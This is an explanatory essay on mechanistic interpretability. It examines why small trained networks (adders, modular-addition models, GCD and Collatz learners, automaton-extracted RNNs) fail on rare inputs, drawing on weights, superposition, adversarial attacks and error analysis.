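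The last row comes from an attempt to reuse a repaired circuit. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an accurate adder into a larger untrained network and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Seven networks trained this way had at most 7 errors per million on either operation. In one of them, 42 of the 48 copied components still contributed to addition, and many also contributed to subtraction. For a single column, the same component seems to produce the results for addition and both directions of subtraction, and later components select one based on the operator and sign. When the researchers kept resetting the copied heads and MLP layers to their original weights during training, accuracy dropped sharply. So the repair carried over to a new task, but only when training could modify it.

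Quirke and colleagues used activation patching to check the circuit component by component. For example, one head reads the units digits when the network writes the tens digit, and it is supposed to detect a carry. Replacing its output with its output from another question should therefore change the tens digit by exactly 1 when the carry differs, and it did. They also plotted the outputs of individual heads along the directions in which those outputs vary most. For several heads, the outputs formed three clusters, matching the three carry states. Heads that read the units digits had what looked like two clusters, which makes sense because the units column has no uncertain state.

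The 2024 patching results are weaker evidence for the TriAdd rule itself. Quirke and colleagues claimed that a first-layer head and the MLP layer at the units position combine the states of the tens and the units. Their experiment showed that these components depend on the two units digits and supply a carry that affects four answer digits, but components that handle only the units would give the same result. A first-layer head can't read a result computed at another position, so the combining probably happens in the second layer. The 2026 revision adds matched controls to the patching experiments, which help to rule out that patching almost any component would have produced the same change.

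The revision also tests whether the circuit is sufficient to do the task without the rest of the network. The circuit kept 0.94 of the accuracy and randomly chosen components kept 0.00, so the result depends on which components are selected. But for a network that makes fewer than 10 errors per million questions, the 6% loss is about 6,000 times the error rate. Components outside the circuit are therefore needed for far more questions than the network gets wrong, and the rare failures could depend on them.

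Quirke and colleagues found some of the missing components when they examined subtraction. They had decided which components mattered by ablating them one at a time, and several heads had seemed unnecessary. But subtraction failed when all of these heads were removed together, and restoring about ten heads recovered it.

The reason is redundancy. If either of two heads is enough on its own, an experimenter who ablates them separately will conclude that neither matters. Larger redundant groups can be missed in the same way. Testing every group is impractical, since a network with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion groups of ten. It is more practical to disable everything that seems unnecessary, see what breaks, and restore components until the network works again. This finds a sufficient group, though there may be others.

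Disabling the component responsible for a faulty rule may not remove the rule from the network, because a redundant component may apply the same rule. A component that looks idle on ordinary questions may handle a rare case, so deleting it could create a new failure.

### Repairing only what is known

The repairs in the addition study all involved training a new network. Quirke and colleagues never corrected the weights of the one-layer adder, and its single layer may have made that impossible. Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had partial success intervening directly on an existing network. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, they raised the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B on 20-digit additions from 2% to 38%.

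The successful networks had both a second layer and enriched data, so their success alone does not show which change was responsible. For long cascades, the evidence points to depth, because training on extra cascades did not fix the one-layer network. For the −000000 answers, it points to data. A clean comparison would report error rates for one- and two-layer networks, each trained with and without enrichment, but the 2024 version has no such table. It reports only that raising the frequency of the known edge cases led to lower loss. The second layer also doubled the number of heads and MLP layers, so depth and size changed together. One-layer networks with four or five heads partly control for this, though they still had one MLP layer.

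Explaining the failure would have saved some effort here, since anyone who knew that a one-layer network can't pass results between positions could have ruled out the extra prediction steps in advance. Choosing two layers didn't require detailed knowledge of the circuit, because people usually make a network bigger when it performs badly. Understanding the circuit was more useful afterwards, for checking that the larger network handled cascades by a method that works at any length and did not merely fail on a different set of questions.

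Enriching the training data depends on someone knowing which examples to add. For addition, the hard cases can be worked out from the arithmetic, because a carry can only pass through columns that sum to 9. Subtraction is just as simple to define, but the case of identical operands is easy to overlook. Once someone had noticed the wrong sign in that case, generating thousands of examples was easy.

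The accuracy tests have the same limitation. The one-layer network failed about as often as its algorithm predicts for random questions, which suggests that the million test questions were mostly random. If so, they contained very few long cascades. The published frequency of 3 in 10,000 for the deepest ten-digit cascades would put 300 of them in the test, but that figure seems to be a miscount. The digit probabilities give much lower numbers for a carry that has to pass through columns summing to 9:

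| Columns the carry passes through | Expected number in a million random ten-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Five or more | 22.5 |
| Six or more | 1.8 |
| Seven or more | 0.14 |
| All nine | 0.00045 |

A ten-digit network could therefore fail on every cascade through seven or more columns and still have about an 87% chance of a perfect score. Quirke and colleagues guard against this by hand-writing test questions for the known edge cases and keeping them out of the training data. Their standard for a trustworthy network requires an understood algorithm, tests of all possible edge cases, and 99.9999% accuracy. The handmade questions cover the cascades, but they can't cover a class of inputs that nobody has thought of. If that class is far rarer than one in a million, the random test will almost certainly miss it too, and even a perfect score sets only a statistical upper limit on how often the network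 fails.

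## How can a network that has learned a workable method still err on some inputs?

The one-layer adder fails on long carries because its method lacks a step. Other networks learn a method that is sound in principle but still err on certain inputs. The weights implementing the method may be slightly inaccurate, the signal carrying the answer may become nearly zero, or two pieces of information may share the same storage and cancel each other out.

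### Weights that almost balance

ARC's ten-weight network takes two numbers as input and should identify the smaller one. It is wrong on about one pair in 13,000, a figure ARC derived from the weights.

ARC first standardised the network by rescaling its weights so that the two input weights are exactly +1 and −1. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden entry by a positive number, and dividing the weights out of it by the same number, doesn't change the network's output because ReLU preserves positive scale factors. After this rescaling, the other weights fall into known ranges, from which the formulas below follow.

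Call the first number *x* and the second *y*, and suppose that *x* is positive. After reading both, the network's hidden state has two entries:

*u* = ReLU(*y* − *αx*) and *v* = ReLU(*γx* − *y*)

Here *α* lies between 0 and 1, and *γ* is 1 or more. The logit for the second position minus the logit for the first is

Δ = *Sv* − *Pu*

where *P* and *S* are positive. If Δ is positive, the network picks *y* as the smaller number. If it is negative, the network picks *x*.

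| Where *y* lies | Entries that are not zero | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Above *γx* | *u* only | −*P*(*y* − *αx*), always negative |
| Below *αx* | *v* only | *S*(*γx* − *y*), always positive |
| Between *αx* and *γx* | both | (*αP* + *γS*)*x* − (*P* + *S*)*y* |

The first two rows give the right answer for any weights in ARC's ranges. If *y* is above *γx*, it is also above *x*, and Δ is negative, as it should be.

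The third row contains the close comparisons. Here Δ changes sign at *y* = *x* only if *αP* + *γS* equals *P* + *S*. Neither entry switches on at exactly the right place, so the network relies on their errors cancelling. Training made the two coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The three regions for negative *x* follow the same pattern, with a second balance of the same kind.

Suppose the coefficient of *x* is too large by 1 part in 2,048. Then Δ changes sign at about *y* = 1.0005*x* instead of *y* = *x*. Given 1 and then 1.0003, the network wrongly picks 1.0003 as the smaller number, though it is right when the order is reversed. It also fails on 1,000 and then 1,000.3, because multiplying both inputs by 1,000 multiplies Δ by 1,000, so its sign depends only on their ratio.

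ARC draws the inputs independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. If you plot each pair as a point, every direction from the centre is then equally likely, and the error rate is the share of directions that lie between the true dividing line and the network's. Near 45 degrees, changing the slope of a line by 1/2,048 turns it by about half as much, 1/4,096 of a radian. This happens on both the positive and the negative side, so the failing directions cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π:

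(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/12,900

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured.

Training does little to remove these errors because fixing one barely lowers the loss. If the right answer has a margin of −*m* and a repair raises it to +*m*, the loss on that input falls by exactly *m*. Even if Δ changed by 10 for each unit of *y*, *m* would be below 0.005 for failing pairs of numbers around 1. Averaged over 13,000 inputs, the repair would lower the loss by less than 0.0000004.

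The hand-built network that never fails has *α* = *γ* = 1. Its two entries are ReLU(*y* − *x*) and ReLU(*x* − *y*), which each switch on exactly at the tie, *x* = *y*. The two are never active together, so they never need to balance.

ARC did something similar for a network with 32 weights that picks the second largest of three numbers. The trained network is right 98.5% of the time and fails roughly 200 times as often as the smaller network. ARC analysed it using approximate symmetries among its weights, then constructed by hand an improved network that is right 99.99% of the time. Since a better set of weights exists, the task itself doesn't explain the errors. But this doesn't prove that every error of the trained network comes from slightly inaccurate weights, since some could come from a somewhat different method.

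### Adding by rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Small networks learn this task very well, but one of the methods they use is less reliable on some inputs.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. They started from a method that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in a small transformer, and named it the Clock algorithm. It has three steps:

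1. Turn each number *a* into a point on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Multiply the coordinates of the two points to obtain the point at the sum of their angles. For example, cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. Give every candidate answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The wrap-around needs no special treatment because 59 steps bring the angle back to its starting point.

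With a single frequency, however, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. It scores 1, while an answer 1/59 of a turn away scores cos(2π/59), or 0.994. Networks therefore add the scores from several frequencies, which widens the margin because answers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. Zhong and colleagues found frequencies of 17, 3 and 44 in one of their networks. If all three are equally strong, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94, so the margin grows from 0.006 to 1.06.

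The multiplication in step 2 is hard for some networks. Attention can do it, because a head multiplies the information it moves by weights it computes. Zhong and colleagues replaced these weights with constants in some networks, which left only additions and ReLUs, and those networks learned a different method.

### A signal that fades when the numbers are opposite

Without multiplication, a network can still average the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between the two angles, which is enough to work out the sum. On a clock face, 2 and 3 are at 60 and 90 degrees, so their midpoint is at 75 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 4 has the same direction, and both pairs add up to 5. On the clock, 11 and 6 also add up to 5, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 255 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and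 the network has to identify which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions look like pairs of opposite slices.

The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The network has to double the half angle and ignore whether the midpoint is on one side or the other. It can do both with absolute values, which are easy to make from ReLUs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. (The two differ by up to 0.17, but trained networks combine many ReLUs to get closer.) The score for a candidate *c* is then approximately

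|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock score. The distance depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle, and ranges from 1 when they are equal to 0 when they are opposite. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8. The right answers are 8 and 10, but the network can't distinguish the pairs by their midpoints.

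With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, because 59 is odd. The pairs nearest to opposite are 29 steps apart, where the factor |cos(29π/59)| ≈ 0.027 shrinks the circle's entire signal to less than 3% of its full strength. These pairs account for two of the 59 possible differences, or 118 of the 3,481 questions. With one circle, the margin on these questions falls from 0.006 to 0.00015, so a slight inaccuracy elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

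Using several frequencies also protects against this, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. The next table uses the Pizza formula with frequencies 17, 3 and 44, and its margins assume that the three circles are equally strong.

| Difference between the numbers | Strength at frequency 17 | Strength at frequency 3 | Strength at frequency 44 | Margin of the right answer |
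|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

At a difference of 26, the first circle contributes almost nothing and the other two are weak, so the margin is the smallest of all 59 differences. The margin is still positive, so the formula gets every question right. But it is only a fourteenth of the margin for two equal numbers, and the loss depends exponentially on the margin. If a network multiplied all these scores by 20, the loss would be about two billionths for equal numbers and 0.37 for numbers 26 apart.

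The networks have a second form of protection. Next to each of the three circles, Zhong and colleagues found a companion circle with its angles doubled. Numbers that are opposite on the original circle almost coincide on the companion, so the companion's signal is strongest where the original's is weakest. Its score is −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). When the two numbers are equal, the first factor is −1, so the companion gives wrong answers higher scores than the right one, and it can only help if it is weaker than the original. The companions matter little in the finished network, where removing them lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.7%, or about ten wrong answers. Earlier in the training of a similar network, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions form early to make up for the weak spots, and that weight decay,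 a penalty on large weights, later shrinks them.

### Low margins, but few observed errors

When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero for certain differences between the two input numbers. With three circles left, accuracy was 91.4%, or about 300 wrong answers, while the Clock network still got everything right. The 91.4% is hard to reconcile with the 99.7% for removing the companions, since both operations should leave the same three circles. Perhaps removing the companions also leaves small remnants of the embedding (the table that turns each number into a list) that the other operation discards.

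The formula in the table above would give 100% accuracy with three circles, so the missing 8.6% must come from differences between the formula and the network. For a single circle, the Pizza formula accounts for about 99.2% of the variance in the network's logits, against 75% for the Clock formula. The remaining variance corresponds to typical deviations of 9% of the logits' spread. On one circle, the gap between the right answer and the next-highest answer is far smaller than this, so a formula can explain almost all the variance and still not predict which questions fail.

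The complete Pizza network made no errors, but Zhong and colleagues found that its logit for the right answer was lower at some differences between the two numbers. Their experiments were also poorly suited to finding natural errors, because they discarded every training run that ended below 100% accuracy on the held-out questions. One network that they examined weight by weight had an average loss of 0.00000062. If this average covers all 3,481 questions, the loss on any one of them was at most 0.0022. So the weak spot at those differences is a property of the method, and whether it leads to errors depends on how many circles a network has and how accurately it combines them.

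The Clock and Pizza algorithms also do not account for all of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues did not work out what the rest were doing.

Later studies disagree about how common the weak spot is. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, both networks arranged their activations in the same flat disc, and the activations were weaker when the two numbers were further apart. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but that networks don't learn it in practice. Networks that placed the two numbers' embeddings side by side, instead of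 adding them, had activations of nearly even strength.

The final logits of some networks are evidence for the opposite conclusion. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's logit varies among questions with the same difference, relative to how much it varies overall. A low value means the difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found values between 0.976 and 0.990 in all its networks, which add modulo 31, so the strength of their signal hardly depends on the difference. Both results can be true if later layers even out a weakness in the first, or if the networks are built differently.

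A network with enough frequencies can even out the signal without any multiplication. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron learned one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible for this modulus. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels.

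For the mathematics, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring. Each frequency then contributes

½(1 + cos *w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

which fades for opposite numbers just as in the Pizza algorithm. But adding up all the frequencies gives a simple result. Apart from a constant factor, every candidate scores −1, plus *p*/2 if it equals *a* + *b*, plus *p*/4 if it equals 2*a* and *p*/4 if it equals 2*b*, where *p* is the modulus. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer 8 scores 10.5, while 6 and 10 score 4.75 and all others −1. He and colleagues call this a "flawed indicator function" because of the two false peaks. The margin is 5.75 for every pair of different numbers, however far apart they are, and 23 for two equal numbers. If such a network did fail, one would expect it to answer with double one of the inputs.

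These results are exact only if the noise cancels completely. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random starting angles answers correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for three idealised networks and calculates the expected margin and variance for each. A network of finite size has some noise left over. In the first proof, each neuron's contribution lies between −2 and 2, so with 512 neurons the noise in the average is at most about 0.09. This noise halves each time the number of neurons quadruples. The network can get a question wrong if its margin is smaller than this noise, even though the method is right.

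Modular addition is a group operation, as is carrying out one rearrangement of objects after another. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, looked for general properties of such operations inside networks trained to perform them. They found hints that networks capture commutativity (*a* + *b* = *b* + *a*), and simple classifiers could predict from a network's activations whether an element belongs to certain subgroups. They could not extract the identity element, which leaves everything unchanged, as 0 does in addition. This would be unsurprising in a network that adds by rotation, since turning by zero degrees needs no separate rule.

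### Two features in one dimension

A network often has to represent more things, called features, than it has dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of a language model that can refer to many more place names than its residual stream has dimensions. A network can store each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and an active feature also slightly activates others. Researchers call this way of storing features superposition, and they call the unwanted activation interference. Superposition works well when few features are active at once, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

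The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 0 most of the time and occasionally 1. The network stores

*h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂

and reads the features back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). There are four cases:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h* | Read back | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
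| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

The ReLUs remove the interference when only one feature is active, but when both are active, the features cancel each other and the network recovers neither.

Suppose each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both are active in 1 input out of 10,000, so superposition has an average squared error of 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002. A network that stores only *x*₁ and always reads *x*₂ as 0 has an error of 1 whenever *x*₂ is active, or 0.01 on average. Superposition's average error is 50 times lower, so training will lead to it. But when both features are active, its error is 2, which is 10,000 times its average, while the error without superposition is never larger than 1.

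This network, unlike the two-number network, has no better set of weights for training to find. One dimension can't hold both values for every input, so some errors are unavoidable. Training puts them on the rare combination, where they add least to the loss. More data with the same frequencies would not change this, but a second dimension would.

The calculation depends heavily on how often the features occur together. If *x*₂ is active in half the cases in which *x*₁ is active, both are active 0.5% of the time. Superposition then has an expected loss of 2 × 0.005 = 0.01, the same as dropping a feature, so it has no advantage. If the features are independent, the two options have the same expected loss when each feature is active half the time, or a third of the time if the network estimates the dropped feature as its average instead of 0. We would therefore expect networks to superpose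 features that seldom occur together, and failures to occur on inputs that combine features rarely combined in training.

### Attacks that use the interference

In the two-feature network, an adversary can hide *x*₁ just by switching on *x*₂. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks on trained networks work this way.

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which the inputs fall into groups and the network must name the group with the largest sum. The network first has to compress the inputs into fewer dimensions than there are groups. Because the right answer depends on simple sums, they could check that the correct group had not changed after an input was altered, and count only the alterations that fooled the network. They searched for these alterations with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's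 loss while limiting the total change.

The best attack can be predicted from the network's geometry. If **v**ⱼ is the direction that stores group *j*, the network's logit for *j* is the overlap between **v**ⱼ and the compressed activations. To move the network's answer from group *j* to group *k* with the smallest total change to the inputs, an attacker changes each input *i* in proportion to the overlap between its direction **v**ᵢ and **v**ₖ − **v**ⱼ. Inputs from groups unrelated to *j* or *k* also change if their directions overlap with **v**ₖ − **v**ⱼ, so the attack looks arbitrary to someone who doesn't know the directions.

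The attacks matched this prediction closely. On a scale where 1 means two changes have the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the similarity between the attacks found and the predicted best attack was 0.97 for six groups in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 groups in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored 0. When the network had as many dimensions as groups, it gave each group a perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any size tested. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one group to be perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other groups did not change its inputs. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the similarity scores, because removing the interference also removed the attacks.

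How often features occur together affects the geometry, as the two-feature example suggests. When the groups were active independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their directions differently, and an attack on one succeeded on another only 18% of the time. When the training data had a strong pattern of which groups appeared together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 94% of the attacks transferred.

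Stevinson and colleagues then tested a vision transformer that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They inserted a narrow layer just before its output to force the classes into 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions, which gave accuracies without attacks of 54%, 67%, 76% and 81% respectively. Narrower layers made the network easier to attack, even relative to its lower accuracy, and made attacks transfer better. But the researchers had created this superposition on purpose. When they gave the same altered pictures to the original network, its logits shifted in a similar way, yet it did not misclassify them. The experiment therefore shows that superposition can make an image classifier fragile, but not how much it contributes to the fragility of an ordinary one.

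It also doesn't measure how often superposition causes errors on unmodified inputs. The 1 in 10,000 in the two-feature example was calculated for an idealised network. In a real network, the rate would depend on how often the interfering features occur together.

Superposition isn't necessary for this kind of fragility either. Stevinson and colleagues attacked a modular addition network that answers every valid input correctly and stores its sines and cosines in perpendicular directions. The network receives each number as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the number's position. The attack adds small fractions along the whole row, which never happens in a valid input. Successful attacks were waves at exactly the frequencies the network uses, and they never transferred to networks with different frequencies. The researchers could use the frequencies to write down an attack on 0 + 0 directly.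 It needed a total change of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the best attack found by computer search and 0.97 for altering a single entry.

Retraining the network with a method that guarantees correct answers for all changes up to a certain size raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 85% for changes of up to 0.005 per entry. Larger changes still defeated the network, and they did so at the same frequencies.

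## What do a network's wrong answers reveal about the rule it learned?

The explanations so far used a network's weights and activations to work out which inputs would fail. Researchers can also collect a network's wrong answers and look for a rule that would produce them. This takes much less work than dissecting the network and doesn't require access to the weights. It suits mathematical tasks especially well, because a program can check any number of answers and researchers can often use the theory of the task to interpret a particular wrong answer.

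### Wrong divisors that follow a rule

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find it for pairs of numbers up to a million, written as sequences of digits. A network working in base 10 was right on 84.7% of random pairs. This figure overstates the network's ability, since 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1. Of the GCDs from 1 to 100, the network got only 13 right.

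Its mistakes on the other 87 were almost perfectly regular. The network behaves as if it had a list of divisors and always answered with the largest one that divides both numbers. In base 10, the list contains 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, each multiplied by 1, 5 or 25. For example, 300,015 and 450,030 have a GCD of 15, but the largest number on the list that divides both is 5, so the network answers 5. A network working in base 2 has only powers of 2 on its list. Since 300,015 is odd, that network answers 1.

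The list also explains the score. Two random numbers have a GCD of *k* with probability 6/(π²*k*²), and summing this over the list gives 84.3%, close to the measured figure.

Which divisors a network learns depends mainly on the number base. In base 10, the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is a multiple of 2 or 5, but not whether it is a multiple of 3. Bases with many small prime factors therefore do best:

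| Base | Prime factors | GCDs up to 100 answered correctly | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 2 | 61.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 81.6% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 13 | 84.7% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 27 | 94.7% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 38 | 96.8% |

Network size hardly mattered. In base 30, a one-layer network with fewer than 300,000 weights reached 93.3%, and a 24-layer network with 714 million weights reached 93.4%.

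The training data made a bigger difference. When training numbers are uniformly random up to a million, 90% of them are above 100,000, and the network almost never sees an easy pair such as 6 and 9. When Charton made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones, the base-10 network went from 13 correct GCDs to 48. In base 1000, the same change gave 71, and also making large GCDs more common raised that to 91. The only GCDs up to 100 still missing were the nine primes from 59 to 97. Under the rule, the network answers 1 for these GCDs, which are rare. A random pair has a GCD of 97 about once in 15,500 draws.

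Yet this network was right on only 97.9% of random pairs, compared with 99.1% for the one with 71 correct GCDs. Under the rule, it should have scored at least 99.3%, the share of random pairs that have one of the 91 GCDs. So about two thirds of its errors seem to be on pairs it should get right under the rule. A likely reason is that pairs with a GCD of 1 made up only 19% of its training data. In base 2, the same change to the training data stopped the network from learning to answer 1 at all.

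### Two rules for the same answers

The base-10 network can also be described as answering with the most common GCD in each group of pairs it can't tell apart. Suppose it can detect only whether 2, 5 and their powers divide both numbers. It then can't distinguish a pair with a GCD of 1 from a pair with a GCD of 3, 7 or 97. About 84% of the pairs in this group have a GCD of 1, so 1 is the best single guess. This rule gives the same answers as "answer with the largest known divisor", because the smallest GCD in a group is always the most common.

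Charton separated the two rules by retraining the network with every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common. The network still put the pairs into the same groups, but its answer for a group changed at every check, made every 300,000 examples. For the pairs above, it answered 1 at one check, mostly 19 at the next, and then 73, 7 and 13. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%. The grouping therefore reflects what the network learned about divisibility, while its answer for each group depends on how common each GCD is in the training data.

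The grouping also indicates how large the loss should be. A network that can identify only the group minimizes its expected loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the group. The answer 97 would get a probability of about 0.00009, so the loss on a pair with a GCD of 97 would be about 9.3. These rare high-loss failures occur because the network can't detect divisibility by 97.

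### The right calculation with the wrong number of steps

*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) applied the same approach to a harder calculation. The Collatz sequence replaces an even number *n* with *n*/2 and an odd number with (3*n* + 1)/2. The networks had to predict the result of a "long step", which starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd. From 53, the odd rule gives 80, and halving gives 40, 20, 10 and 5, so the answer is 5. A program for this needs two loops. In this example, the first runs once and the second runs four times.

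They trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion. Nearly all the even bases reached 88% or more, while the odd bases clustered at a few levels:

| Bases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16, 24, 32 | 99.7% |
| 9, 15, 17, 45 | about 82% |
| 7, 21, 27, 31 and seven other odd bases | about 71% |
| 5, 13, 19, 29, 35, 37, 53, 55 | about 56% |
| 11 | 37% |
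| 3 | 25% |

The levels come from the loop lengths. If the first loop runs *u* times and the second *h* times, the share of odd numbers with that combination is (1/2)^(*u* + *h*). The base-3 network has learned only *u* = *h* = 1, which covers 25% of inputs. The base-11 network has also learned *u* = 2 with *h* = 1, which adds 12.5%. All the networks learn the combinations in roughly the same order, shortest loops first, and are almost always right on inputs with combinations they have learned.

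The base-27 network gave an even answer to a quarter of the questions, although the right answer is always odd. These even answers made up 88% of its errors, compared with the half expected if it guessed whether the answer was odd or even. Charton and Narayanan found that most of its wrong answers were exactly 2, 4 or 8 times the right one. The network has learned to halve up to three times after one application of the odd rule, so for 53 it stops too early and answers 10 instead of 5. If the first loop (applying the odd rule) is too long, the networks usually calculate as if it had the longest length they know and the second loop (halving) had length 1.

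They report that in over 90% of failures the network does the right kind of calculation but gets the loop lengths wrong. This doesn't fit the most accurate networks. In base 32, the network got 265 of 100,000 test answers wrong, 212 of them for numbers whose first loop runs ten times or more. One in 512 odd numbers is like this, so about 195 would be expected in the test. But 93% of the wrong answers were within 1% of the right one, while a wrong loop length would usually put the answer off by a factor such as 2 or ⅔. On average, about half the digits in a wrong answer were correct, mostly those at the two ends. Loop lengths therefore explain which numbers these networks get wrong, but not the wrong answers they give.

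More examples of the rare class helped only some networks. When Charton and Narayanan made long first loops as common as short ones in the training data, the base-24 network's accuracy rose from 99.7% to 100% (rounded), but the base-33 network's fell from 89% to zero.

### Searching for wrong answers

Random tests tend to miss rare errors. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents a way to search for them. The recurrent networks in the paper read a string of characters and either accept or reject it. The method is meant to produce a finite automaton that accepts the same strings. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, and each character it reads determines its next state. It accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state.

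The method uses L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* needs the answers to two kinds of question:

- *Does the network accept this string?* Running the network answers this. After enough answers, L* proposes the smallest automaton that fits them.
- *Does the proposed automaton agree with the network on every string?* Nobody can test every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a cruder automaton from the network itself, by dividing its possible hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state.

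If the two automata disagree about a string, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample, and L* adds states to account for it. If the cruder automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its regions. This continues until the two automata agree or time runs out.

The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven simple languages often used as tests, taking under two seconds each time. But some networks with perfect scores had not learned the intended rule. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. A 1.6-second search found that it also accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such string in 400 seconds. The test set missed the problem because its invalid addresses, like those in training, were made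 by a program that altered valid ones.

Another network was supposed to accept strings that contain 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s in that order, with letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed an automaton for exactly this rule, and it agreed with the network on all 22,000 training and test strings. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepts "aca11", which the automaton rejects. Stopping at this automaton would have given a simple but wrong explanation of the network, even though it fitted every available example.

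A counterexample proves that the network doesn't follow the proposed rule, but it may not reveal the rule the network does follow. The last automaton that L* built for the email network had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network does. They also point out that the two automata can agree and still not match the network, since both could be wrong about the same string.

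### Error counts that mislead

Error statistics can also suggest a false cause. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. One network got 57% of 20-digit sums right, and nearly all its failures involved at least three carries, two of them consecutive. Usually only a few digits were wrong, most often the two leading ones.

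A column produces a carry with probability 0.45 if it receives none and 0.55 if it receives one, so about 98.5% of random 20-digit sums have at least three carries, with two of them consecutive. A network that failed completely at random would produce nearly the same statistic, so the statistic is little evidence that carries cause the failures.

Jelassi and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for different numbers of carries, which is a better test. Sums below the threshold rarely failed, but there are few of them unless they are generated deliberately. Above the threshold, more carries or longer runs of them made no difference. By contrast, the one-layer adder makes errors on cascades that have a known cause inside the network. Consecutive carries are also not the same as a cascade, since in 66+66 each column produces its own carry and none has to pass through a column that sums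 to 9.

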